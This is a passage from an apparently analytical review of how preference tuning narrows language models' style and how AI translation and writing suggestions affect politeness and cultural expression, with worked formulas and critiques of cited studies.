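Here α measures how much raters favour typical text. Substituting this into the solution gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

When α is positive, the exponent is above 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. Among answers of equal quality, this works like lowering the temperature for whole answers.

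Suppose a model writes office emails that are blunt with probability 0.2, neutral with probability 0.5 and warm with probability 0.3, and all three kinds are equally good. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.008, 0.125 and 0.027, and dividing each by their total, 0.16, gives the new probabilities. The table also includes a forum where blunt replies are the most common.

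| Style | Email, before | Email, after | Forum, before | Forum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Warm | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

If we score blunt as 0, neutral as 0.5 and warm as 1, the emails' average barely changes (0.55 to 0.56), while their standard deviation falls from 0.35 to 0.23. The forum replies also become less varied, but their average falls from 0.35 to 0.13. Typicality bias concentrates the output on the most likely style, which on this forum is blunt, so it makes the model's replies blunter.

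The example treats each style as a single answer, but the formula applies to individual wordings, which could give neutral prose an advantage. Suppose a model is equally likely to be blunt or neutral, but splits the blunt half among ten wordings at 5% each and the neutral half between two stock phrases at 25% each. With an exponent of 3, the neutral phrases end up with 96% of the probability. If courtesy is more formulaic than rudeness, typicality bias could favour it even on a fairly rude forum. Comparing the probabilities that a base model gives to individual rude and polite replies would test this.

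### How strong is typicality bias?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, then measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token in a base model. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. When one answer was one standard deviation more typical than the other, raters found it more helpful about 59% of the time.

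A clear, well-organised answer is probably both more helpful and easier to predict than an equally correct but muddled one, so part of the estimate may reflect clarity.

A bigger problem with using these figures in the formula is that α was estimated for the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the total is 100 times the average, so α in the formula should be about 0.0057, not 0.57. With β at 0.1, this lowers the exponent from 6.7 to 1.06. In the email example, an exponent of 6.7 would make 97% of emails neutral, while 1.06 would raise the neutral share only from 50% to 51%. Even with β at 0.01, the share would be only 59%. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show that the bias is strong enough to cause mode collapse.

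Zhang and colleagues also tested four other preference datasets with five smaller base models, and the preferred answer was more likely under the base model in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This comparison doesn't control for quality. The rate also tended to be higher for larger base models, as we would expect if they were simply better at recognising good answers.

GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, and Song describes a general move from human raters to AI judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether a model's preference for predictable writing grows as its own writing becomes more predictable. They used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, saved at several stages of training. The models from each stage wrote stories and then judged pairs of stories by the other family.

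Tuning made the stories more predictable. The tuned OLMo models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base version's, and the tuned Zephyr models' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising, as measured by a base model from the other family. But when choosing the better of two stories, the tuned judges hardly favoured the predictable one more than the base judges did. The study used only ten prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about 5 percentage points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

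Nearly all the fall in surprise came with instruction tuning, and the stories became slightly less predictable to the outside reader after DPO. Zephyr's training recipe uses UltraFeedback (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*), a dataset in which Zhang and colleagues found the bias. If the bias had a strong effect, DPO should have made Zephyr's stories more predictable.

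Typicality bias could explain why van Nuenen found rewritten stories easier to predict than the originals. But it should make rare wording rarer, which doesn't fit GPT-4o's overuse of "tapestry" or the rare word combinations that Clark and colleagues found in newer models.

### How a 60:40 preference becomes 98:2

Slocum and colleagues show that preference tuning can remove variety because raters disagree, even if they don't favour typical text.

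Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The usual way to turn such choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

P(raters prefer A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

To match the raters, the reward for A must exceed the reward for B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula for the best new model divides this gap by β before taking the exponential. With β at 0.1, the gap becomes 4.05, and A's odds against B go up by a factor of

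exp(4.05) = (0.6/0.4)^10 ≈ 58

If the two answers started out equally likely, the model now gives A about 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows the result for three values of β, each with equal starting odds.

| Raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 51:49 | 60:40 | 98:2 |
| 60:40 | 60:40 | 98:2 | Almost always A |
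| 80:20 | 80:20 | 99.9999% A | Almost always A |

Slocum and colleagues argue that even if raters hardly care which of two synonyms a sentence contains, the tuned model will use one of them nearly all the time. This is true of a 51:49 preference when β is 0.01, but not when β is 0.1. An exact tie would leave the model's original odds unchanged.

Unlike typicality bias, this mechanism can make a rare choice common. If a word had a one in a thousand chance of appearing in an answer, and 60% of raters preferred the version that contained it, the mechanism would multiply its odds by 58 and raise its chance to about 5%. A mild preference among raters for literary vocabulary could therefore lead a model to use "tapestry" often.

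The derivation assumes that the reward matches raters' choices exactly and that training reaches the best possible solution. Real training may fall well short of that solution, so the 98:2 ratio is a better guide to the direction of the pressure than to its size.

Exaggerating the majority's preference can also be useful. If raters sometimes choose the worse answer by mistake, exaggeration works like a majority vote and removes the error. Slocum and colleagues used one dataset in which raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and they think much of this was noise. Disagreements about tone are more likely to reflect taste, and in that case exaggeration removes something that some users want.

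Researchers disagree about which part of the objective is responsible. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to maximising the average reward, with the KL term only counteracting it. The formula supports the second view, because without the KL term the best model would always give the answer with the highest reward. But Slocum and colleagues are still right that a single β controls both how varied the output is and how closely the model follows the reference, so developers can't adjust one without the other. Their proposed method separates the two.

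Changing the training algorithm is unlikely to solve the problem. RLHF and DPO have the same best solution. GX-Chen et al. (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that objectives of this kind cause collapse whichever algorithm a developer uses.

### Why a compromise can win

Majority amplification doesn't by itself favour neutral prose. If most raters like warmth, the model will become warm. But neutral prose can win even when few raters like it best, as in this invented group:

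| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Warm | Neutral | Blunt |
| 35% | Blunt | Neutral | Warm |
| 12.5% | Neutral | Warm | Blunt |
| 12.5% | Neutral | Blunt | Warm |

Only a quarter of these raters put neutral first, but neutral beats warm by 60% to 40% because everyone who puts blunt first prefers neutral to warm. It also beats blunt by 65% to 35%, because everyone who puts warm first prefers neutral to blunt.

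If we fit the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of all three comparisons, the neutral style gets the highest reward. With equal starting odds and β at 0.1, the best new model writes in a neutral style more than 98% of the time, even though 75% of raters wanted something else.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) mentions an earlier finding that fits this example. When raters have different criteria, learning one reward from all their choices amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that gives an option points for every alternative a voter ranks below it. This method favours options that few people dislike.

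This seems the best explanation of why preference tuning would favour the middle in particular, but it depends on raters having preferences like those in the table. Zhao and Hawkins found that people tended to prefer models' feedback to other people's, but that doesn't show how they would rank blunt, neutral and warm versions of the same feedback. Asking raters to rank all three would show whether neutral is a common second choice.

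### A courteous assistant by design

Some of the change in style may be intentional. A developer can get a measured tone by writing example answers in that tone, telling raters to reward it, or asking for it in a system prompt. Song describes another method, Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises answers according to written principles. The same principles then guide the preference labels, so the labels will favour courtesy if the principles do.

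The example answers may matter most during instruction tuning. Skobelev and colleagues argue that this kind of training does not inherently narrow a model's output. They measure narrowing with the collision ratio, which is how often two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, divided by how often two answers from the target population match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the population.

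On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough training on people's answers, the ratios for all four came close to 1. The researchers also trained the models on human solutions to programming problems, measuring how similar the solutions were instead of looking for exact matches. These ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides, so training made some models less varied and others more varied.

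By analogy, a model should reproduce a wide range of styles if it learns from varied human writing, but a single helpful voice if it learns from thousands of answers in that voice. This could explain why instruction tuning accounts for so much of the narrowing in some models. But tone is very different from survey answers and computer programs. A chat model's example answers may also be too few, or too unlike users' requests, for its style to match them closely.

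A deliberate character should mainly shift a model's style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt from ChatGPT, its style moved by similar amounts in all genres, as we would expect if the prompt imposed one style on everything. A deliberate character would also easily explain the near-absence of swearing, since a company has commercial reasons to avoid it. Bookish phrasing in casual conversation is harder to explain this way, because a developer has little reason to ask for it.

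Developers' intentions are an even weaker explanation for flattening in translation. A developer who wants a polite assistant doesn't necessarily want it to make other people's complaints polite. If a model does this, it may be applying a politeness rule meant for its own replies to the text it translates.

### Telling the causes apart

Spread can fall under all four explanations, so a fall does little to show which one is right. The change in the average is more informative.

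| Proposed cause | Where style moves | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess under uncertainty | The typical style for that kind of text | Little change |
| Typicality bias | The likeliest wording in the reference model | Either direction, or none |
| Majority amplification | The style raters prefer, or a compromise | A shift if raters' taste differs from the reference model's habits |
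| Intended character | The developer's chosen tone | A shift, similar across texts |

An experiment could separate the second and third causes by starting from a model whose most likely style isn't the one raters prefer. Researchers could train a small open model on forum replies until about half its output was blunt, then write blunt, neutral and warm versions of the same replies. Ordinary raters would choose between two versions at a time, and the researchers would use their choices for preference tuning. The model should become blunter if typicality bias dominates, and more courteous if the raters favour courtesy and majority amplification dominates.

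The researchers could repeat the training with labels from coin flips. Under the formula, random labels would leave the style unchanged, so any narrowing would have to come from some other part of the training. The researchers could also vary β. At β = 1, a 60:40 preference should produce a 60:40 split if the two styles started out equally likely. If the output still collapsed into one style, the majority amplification described by the formula couldn't be the reason.

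Translation needs a different test, in which the model rates how polite a message is before translating it. If its ratings were accurate but its translations were still too mild, uncertainty about the source couldn't be the main cause. Researchers could then repeat the translations with a system prompt that asks for a blunt assistant. If the translations became blunter too, the model would be applying its own character to other people's words.

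## What does the flattening cost users in different cultures?

If a manager in Osaka expects a request to contain three softening phrases and a manager in Chicago expects one, an email with two will seem brusque in Osaka and oddly humble in Chicago. A style halfway between two norms can therefore be wrong for both, and a single default will tend to work worst for the people whose norms are furthest from it.

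The earlier results for Japanese, Chinese and Czech suggest that models serve some languages worse than others. But style scores don't measure whether a reader took offence or a writer lost something they valued.

Havaldar and colleagues illustrate the problem with an American who refers to her professor by his first name, intending to be polite. A language model translates her message into Japanese without changing the content, and the Japanese reader finds it slightly impolite because Japanese norms discourage calling a professor by his first name. This is an illustration, not an experimental result. The politeness is lost because the model keeps the first name, not because it flattens the message. To keep the message polite, the model would have to change how she refers to him.

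### When grammar forces a choice

English speakers can say "you" to a judge or a toddler, but a translator has to choose between "tu" and "vous" in French, and between "du" and "Sie" in German. Neither language has a form in the middle. A model that always picks the formal word will sound right in a letter to a bank but cold in a note to a sister.

Japanese and Korean require many more choices of this kind. *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors* (2023) notes that speakers of both languages show respect through verbs, pronouns, titles and even ordinary nouns, so a Japanese speaker uses one word for a home in casual contexts and another in polite ones. Keigo, the Japanese system of respectful language, expresses respect for superiors and outsiders, humility about oneself and formality. According to *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), misusing it may even seem rude, so adding honorifics everywhere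 isn't a safe choice for a model.

*Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues* (2023) explains that the right level of politeness in Japanese depends on the speakers' social status and the context. An English sentence often contains no clue to either. If a model always produced the usual polite form, it would erase the difference between how people talk to a boss and how they talk to a friend, even if it interpreted the English correctly.

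One remedy is to let the user choose how polite the translation should be. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) describes an early version, in which a marker added to each source sentence specified whether the translation should be polite. In a small English-to-Korean test, the program got the level right in 30 of 44 sentences when set to formal and 35 of 44 when set to informal. The meaning stayed exactly the same across levels in 43 of 50 sentences.

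Translation has improved a great deal since then, but every system that Haznitrama and Oh tested on Korean and three other languages was still weakest at social fit.

### English emails to Japanese supervisors

In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) tested a situation much like the professor's. American employees of a technology company wrote five fictional emails to a supervisor: a request for more time, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese under three prompts. The first only asked for a translation. The second told the model to act as an experienced translator, said that an American was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite, respectful tone. The third added rules of Japanese business etiquette, such as addressing a superior by surname and job title.

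A Japanese research assistant counted features of the translations. Then 50 native Japanese speakers rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how appropriate each of the 15 translations was in politeness, directness and formality, and how willing they would be to do what the email asked.

| | English originals | Plain prompt | Reader described | Etiquette rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
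| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Intensifiers, as in "terribly sorry" | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Appropriateness | – | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Willingness to comply | – | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept every first name and attached an honorific suffix to the supervisor's, a bit like writing "Mr John". The English emails were full of "I", but the model dropped nearly all pronouns in Japanese, where writers normally omit them. Under the more detailed prompts, it switched to surnames and stopped thanking the supervisor in advance for agreeing. The first names in the last column come from signatures, because the etiquette rules called for the sender's full name. Directness hardly changed under any prompt.

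The readers slightly preferred the more adapted versions. Appropriateness rose by 0.31 points from the plain prompt to the one with etiquette rules, a bit over a third of the standard deviation between readers. Even the plain translations scored well above the midpoint of 4. Most of the gain came with the second prompt, and the further gain from the etiquette rules could be due to chance. The standard deviations for appropriateness (0.83, 0.91 and 0.84) don't support Tenzer and colleagues' suggestion that the readers' judgements became more consistent as the guidance increased.

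We can't say how good a score of 5.83 is, because the readers didn't rate any emails by Japanese employees or human translators. The second prompt also changed several things at once, so the improvement might come from the request for politeness rather than the information about the reader.

Names would be harder to fix in real emails. The sample email is addressed to "[Supervisor's first name]", which a model can easily replace with a placeholder for a surname. But if a real email began "Dear Kenji", the model couldn't work out Kenji's surname from the greeting.

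### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

Translation tools affect how people come across in someone else's language, but autocomplete tools can also affect how people write in a language they already use. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had always lived in their country of birth. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with GPT-4o suggestions, and the rest wrote without help.

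Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, celebrity or public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. When a writer with the assistant paused, it suggested up to ten words in grey, which the writer could accept by pressing Tab. The writer then had to type at least one character before getting another suggestion.

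The Indian participants used the assistant more, with suggestions making up 53% of their average text, compared with 42% for the Americans. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians more often had to modify the suggestions they accepted, in 63.5% of texts compared with 59.4% for Americans. The evidence for this second difference is much weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested 100 random resamples of each group's texts as if each resample were a new observation. With 144 Indian texts and 116 American ones, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.5).

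### Did Americans gain more time?

With suggestions, Indians took 35% less time to finish (180 seconds instead of 278) and Americans took 30% less (161 instead of 232). The difference between the two savings wasn't significant, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that the assistant gave Americans greater efficiency gains.

The claim relies on another measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted, on which Americans scored higher. Accepting more suggestions lowers this score even when writing speed stays the same. Two people who both write 20 words a minute would score 10 and 5 if the first accepted two suggestions and the second accepted four. The researchers left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions, but that doesn't solve the problem. A fairer measure would compare the time each suggestion saved. The evidence for unequal productivity gains is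 therefore poor.

### Did Indians start to write like Americans?

The researchers measured similarity by comparing embeddings of texts on the same topic. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without the assistant and 0.54 with it. Texts within each country also became more alike, by about the same amount in both countries.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, warn that this kind of similarity can rise or fall just because texts get longer or shorter. Length probably doesn't explain the increase here, because the four groups wrote texts of similar length, and Liu and Shu classified five studies as having this type of design and embedding and rated none of them at risk. But the statistical test treated nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent when they came from only 118 people, so it overstates how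 certain the increase is.

The similarity score also doesn't show which group's writing changed. To find out, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. The suggestions brought Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unassisted writing, and Americans' writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to Indians' unassisted writing.

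This is consistent with a drift towards American style, but the results could look the same if both groups moved towards GPT-4o's own style and Indians moved further because they accepted more of its text. The researchers argue that this difference in use is part of how the tool affects the two cultures, not a flaw in the comparison. That is reasonable if the question is what happens to Indian users. To learn whether those users' writing was becoming more American or more like GPT-4o's, the researchers would also need texts that GPT-4o wrote alone.

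A classifier gives better evidence that something distinctive was lost. It correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6% of unassisted texts and 83.5% of assisted ones. For emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 55% of the time, so the classifier lost over four-fifths of its advantage over guessing on emails, compared with about a fifth across all texts.

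The researchers trained a new classifier on the assisted texts, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the drop, though it might in the test by Sourati and colleagues. The email result is uncertain because it comes from just 118 emails and could reflect the reasons people gave for their leave as well as their style.

Suggestions also made the Indians' vocabulary more varied, as rewriting did in van Nuenen's stories. Without suggestions, the Indians used a less varied vocabulary than the Americans, but the difference disappeared when they had them. The Americans' vocabulary stayed about the same.

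### Pizza, Christmas and Diwali

The assistant's first suggestions were Western. It always suggested pizza or sushi first for food and Christmas first for a festival, and its first suggestion for a celebrity never matched the one an Indian participant wrote about. But most people ignored these suggestions. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of the 24 Indians without the assistant (13%) and 5 of the 36 with it (14%). Three Indians with the assistant chose sushi and none without it did, but that difference could easily be chance.

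Suggestions may have changed how people described their topics more than which topics they chose. An unassisted text about Diwali mentions worshipping the goddess Laxmi and honouring cows, while one written with suggestions ends with "happiness and warmth". Assisted writing also described biryani as having "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the assistant removed cultural details, such as firecrackers. But their sample of an assisted text mentions fireworks, lamps and new clothes. Counting the specific details in every text, without knowing which writers had help, would be more convincing than a few contrasting examples.

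### Newer experiments

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, used similar tasks and the same model with 73 Indians and 76 Americans. They confirmed that Indians relied on suggestions more, with 44% of their text coming from the assistant, compared with 18% for Americans. Because every participant had the assistant, the study can't confirm that suggestions make the two groups more alike.

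Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, came closer to repeating the main test. Full-time workers in Japan and the United States wrote to a supervisor in their own languages, which removed the complication of writing in a second language. Each person first wrote an email alone, then two more with ready-made drafts that they could edit or ignore.

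One draft was relatively direct and the other was deferential. The researchers call these styles low-context and high-context, the anthropologist Edward Hall's terms for cultures where people state their meaning explicitly and cultures where they leave more of it to the situation. In the direct draft of a request for leave, the writer says that missing a friend's wedding is "truly not an option for me". The deferential draft ends by apologising for "this selfish request".

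The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and other signs of indirectness or deference. When they wrote on their own, the 86 Japanese participants in the analysis used significantly more of these than the 89 Americans. The table shows how the number per 100 words changed with each draft.

| Writers | Direct draft | Deferential draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

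Each group changed most when the draft clashed with its own norms. Americans given the deferential draft apologised to their bosses, so the influence isn't limited to Western styles displacing others. Writers moved towards the style of the draft they were given, rather than towards a neutral style.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts influence writers more when they don't fit the writer's culture. A simpler explanation is that people hardly edited the drafts. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in a finished email came from the draft. If everyone submits nearly the same text, the people whose usual style differs most from it will show the biggest change, even if nobody finds an unfamiliar style especially persuasive.

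Little of a person's own style seems to have remained in the assisted emails. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra marker of deference per 100 words in someone's unassisted email corresponded to only about 0.07 more in the assisted emails. (The published coefficient, −0.93, is for the change from the unassisted email, so the slope is 1 − 0.93.) The assisted emails had almost no responsiveness to the writer, in the sense used earlier. One short email is a noisy measure of a person's style, and that noise pulls the slope towards zero, so the true figure is probably higher.

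These results exaggerate what would happen in an ordinary office. Everyone with the same scenario and type of draft got the same text, whereas a real assistant would respond to each person's request. The researchers also chose the most direct and most deferential drafts from a larger set. Drafts that models wrote from Japanese prompts averaged 10.5 markers per 100 words, compared with 7.8 from English prompts, so a Japanese worker who asks in Japanese would probably get something closer to local norms. The analysis also includes only people who asked for both drafts, which was 97% of the Japanese participants but 64% of the Americans. Some Americans avoided the assistant because they wanted to sound genuine.

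### Dialects of English

Country is a crude stand-in for a way of writing. One Indian participant in the study by Agarwal and colleagues wrote, without the assistant, "I used to worship goddess Laxmi along with my family". In Indian English, "used to" can describe something a person still does. An assistant that changed "I used to worship" to "I worship" would make the sentence clearer to an American and less Indian. Neither the similarity scores nor the classifier isolates features like this one. Counting them in assisted and unassisted texts would directly test whether suggestions remove dialect.

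The problem also affects models' replies to users. Fleisig and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 defaulted to standard English when users wrote in other varieties, such as Nigerian or Jamaican English. Native speakers judged the replies to those varieties more condescending and more prone to stereotyping. Both models are old, so the finding is better evidence of how the problem began than of how current models behave.

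Gao and colleagues cite research in which people felt that writing assistants didn't represent their sociolect, the variety of language their social group uses. But copying the user's dialect isn't an obvious solution. Sakai and colleagues warn that automatic adaptation can rely on stereotypes, guess wrongly or come across as mimicry. A model can also use a dialect's grammar but get its mood wrong, as GPT-4o did when it wrote overly positive African-American Vernacular English.

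### Which harms have researchers measured?

The experiments measured changes in texts much more often than harm to people. Only Tenzer and colleagues asked recipients what they thought, and they found modest harm. Those recipients were imagining that they were supervisors, so a real manager might mind more, or might make allowances for a foreign colleague.

Agarwal and colleagues infer more serious consequences from their results, which they describe as concrete evidence of "AI colonialism". They say repeated exposure to Western suggestions could lead to feelings of cultural inferiority, but their experiment didn't measure those feelings or any effect of repeated exposure. They also worry that Western suggestions could make emails too direct and informal for cultures with stricter hierarchies. But one of the most common suggestions in their email task contained "finds you well", which is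 formulaic and fairly formal.

Sakai and colleagues propose that the effect could spread as recipients get used to the style of assisted emails, adjust what they expect and start to write that way themselves. This is plausible, but the study measured only the style of emails that were written in a single session and that nobody received. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure any lasting change in norms.

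Researchers could follow up fairly cheaply by showing those emails to Japanese and American managers without saying which ones had started as drafts. If Japanese managers thought less of colleagues who used the direct draft, that would be a measured harm. If they noticed no difference, the loss would matter mainly to writers who care about sounding like themselves.

The reader's culture matters as much as the writer's. An American who joins a Japanese company might want the deferential draft that counts as "misaligned" in the experiment. An Indian engineer writing to a client in Ohio may want the tool to move her text some way towards American conventions, but the same change would be a loss in a story for her family. Participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues wrote three of their four texts for no particular reader, so we can't tell from the results whether such changes were closer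 to what they wanted or to a loss.

### When standard prose helps

Without a model's help, many people who write in a second language would produce slow, effortful English that readers may judge harshly, rather than vivid English. The Indian participants in the experiment saved an average of 99 seconds per text. Agarwal and colleagues also cite earlier work by Daniel Buschek and colleagues in which non-native speakers got more use out of suggestions than native speakers did. So a higher acceptance rate may partly reflect a greater benefit, though it also gives the model more influence over the text.

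The experiment doesn't show clearly that the suggestions corrected Indian writers' English. A grammar checker found fewer errors in assisted texts from both countries, but the drop was statistically significant only for Americans. The researchers switched off the spelling rules because the checker flagged Indian names as mistakes, so the results don't include any help with spelling. They also didn't ask employers or teachers to judge the texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the assistant saved anyone from being penalised for their English.

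Translation offers a similar benefit. The American employees could write emails that Japanese readers found appropriate without knowing keigo. Without the model, they would have had to write in English or hire a translator. For an everyday request, even the model's plain translation might be better than either.

Writers who learned standard formal English before chatbots existed face a different problem, because their writing now resembles machine text. In *Model Style Is So Cringe*, a teacher describes warning students away from the rhythms of model prose. Some international students replied that they had learned to write academic English that way. The teacher then became more careful, and reports that these students often found their own concise styles after looking closely at the language together.

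One teacher's experience can't show how common this is, but it suggests that the spread of model prose can harm even people who never use a model. They may have to give up a style that took years to learn, or risk readers assuming that a machine wrote their work.

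## Is human writing itself becoming less varied?

Models narrow the style of many texts they rewrite, and suggestions from one model made Indian and American writers sound more alike. The effect on published writing as a whole also depends on how many people use models, how much of the output they keep, and how everyone else reacts. A website can become more uniform because machine-written text displaces human text, or because people start to write more like one another. Most of the evidence can't distinguish between these two causes.

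### Monthly variance since 2018

Sourati and colleagues measured spread directly in three collections that begin in January 2018:

- 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts
- 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local news sites in the United States
- 80,238 abstracts of papers on language technology and computer vision from the research archive arXiv

The Patch articles end in November 2023 and the other two collections a year later. For each month, the researchers calculated the variance of the five complexity measures from their rewriting experiment and averaged the results. They also used the detection program Binoculars to estimate how many of each month's texts a model had written.

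They then fitted a line to the monthly variance, allowing it to jump and change slope when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. They also used a Granger test to check whether adding past AI use improves a forecast of the variance based on its own past values.

| | Trend before ChatGPT | Immediate change | Trend afterwards | Does past AI use improve the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
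| Reddit | No clear trend | None detected | Downwards | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Patch | Slightly upwards | Large drop | Downwards, but only just significant (p = 0.049) | No (p = 0.114) |
| arXiv | Downwards | None detected | Downwards, more steeply | Yes (p = 0.036) |

The downward turn after ChatGPT is the only result that all three collections share. Sourati and colleagues describe an immediate drop as a general finding, but it occurred only in Patch. ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused such a sudden drop, because local reporters would have had to adopt it almost at once. A change in Patch's contributors or format might explain it better.

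The arXiv abstracts had been growing more alike for nearly five years before ChatGPT was released, so something else must have started the trend. After the release, their variety declined almost three times as fast. AI tools may have contributed to this, but a rush of papers about language models could have had a similar effect.

It is hard to tell how much variety disappeared, because the published coefficients seem to be in standard deviations of the monthly series. They measure the decline relative to the series' ordinary ups and downs, so the variance could have fallen by 2% or by 40%.

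The Granger results for Reddit are also fragile. The test used AI shares from the previous 20 months, although only 24 months of data follow ChatGPT's release. Many of those shares therefore predate the release, when most of the stories that Binoculars flagged were probably false alarms. The test also fits 41 coefficients to 62 monthly observations. A significant result means only that past AI use helps forecast variety, not that more AI use predicts less variety.

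The variance includes the texts that models wrote, so it could fall even if no person had changed how they write. It could also rise. Suppose a model writes 10% of a forum's stories, and its stories have half the variance of human ones. If the two kinds have the same average style, the forum's total variance falls by 5%. If the averages are one human standard deviation apart, the total is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1² = 1.04

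This is 4% more than before, because the forum now contains two clusters. If the model wrote 90% of the stories, the total variance would be 0.64. A site could therefore become more varied when machine text first arrives and much less varied once it dominates. Recalculating the variance using only stories that the detector classed as human would come closer to showing whether people's own writing had changed.

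### More AI vocabulary, more AI text

Counts of AI-favoured words measure how much word use has shifted, but not how varied it is. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first half of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with what the journalists had written. Among 100,000 English sentences, a form of "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with this meaning were among the words the model overused most in 24 of the 34 languages.

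Juzek then took the 20 most overused words in each language and checked how common they were in news articles before and after ChatGPT. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, with an average increase of 15.1% across all 34. Words that the model and the journalists had used equally often became 4.5% less common on average.

The frequency of the overused words rose by 89% in Romanian and 71% in German but fell by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese. The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this, so the average across many languages is more trustworthy than the figure for any one.

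Juzek notes that the result doesn't mean languages are already becoming more similar overall, and cites a study of English news that found more AI vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

Some of the rise must come from text that models wrote. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center report, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 490,000 English web pages from an archive of the public web. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The share was 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's release, but Pew could date only 10% to 15% of pages, and these may not be typical.

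Bestvater and colleagues also report that words such as "delve" and "testament" have more than doubled in frequency since 2023. Two-thirds of that increase happened between the first and second halves of 2023, when their combined rate rose from 11.9 to 21.4 per 10,000 words. The rate peaked at about 28 in late 2025 and was 26.0 in 2026. The 11.9 figure comes from dated pages less than about seven months old, so the sample was probably small and unusual. Em dashes are better evidence of a continuing shift, because their rate rose from 4.6 per 10,000 words in late 2024 to 11.2 in 2026.

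A larger study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), covers more than 5 million pages and corrects for detector errors. It estimates that nearly 25% of pages contained AI-generated text by August 2026. Pew's estimate of 10% is probably lower because the two studies differ in sampling, detection and what counts as an AI page. Pew's English-only sample can't explain the gap, because AI text is more common in English than in other languages.

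The larger study also found that AI text is most common on the pages least central in the web's network of links. So people probably read less of it than its overall share suggests, which should limit how quickly they pick up its style.

### Do the same writers change?

Different people may be writing in different years of these collections. Following the same individuals over time avoids this problem. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Doshi and Li tracked 2,100 users of the chat platform Discord who had written enough both before and after ChatGPT's release. They also followed overall trends in computer science papers on arXiv.

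They scored each text with two models. One was a version of GPT-2 that they trained only on text from before 2022, and the other was Llama 3 8B. For each text they calculated

gap = (GPT-2's surprise per character) − (Llama's surprise per character)

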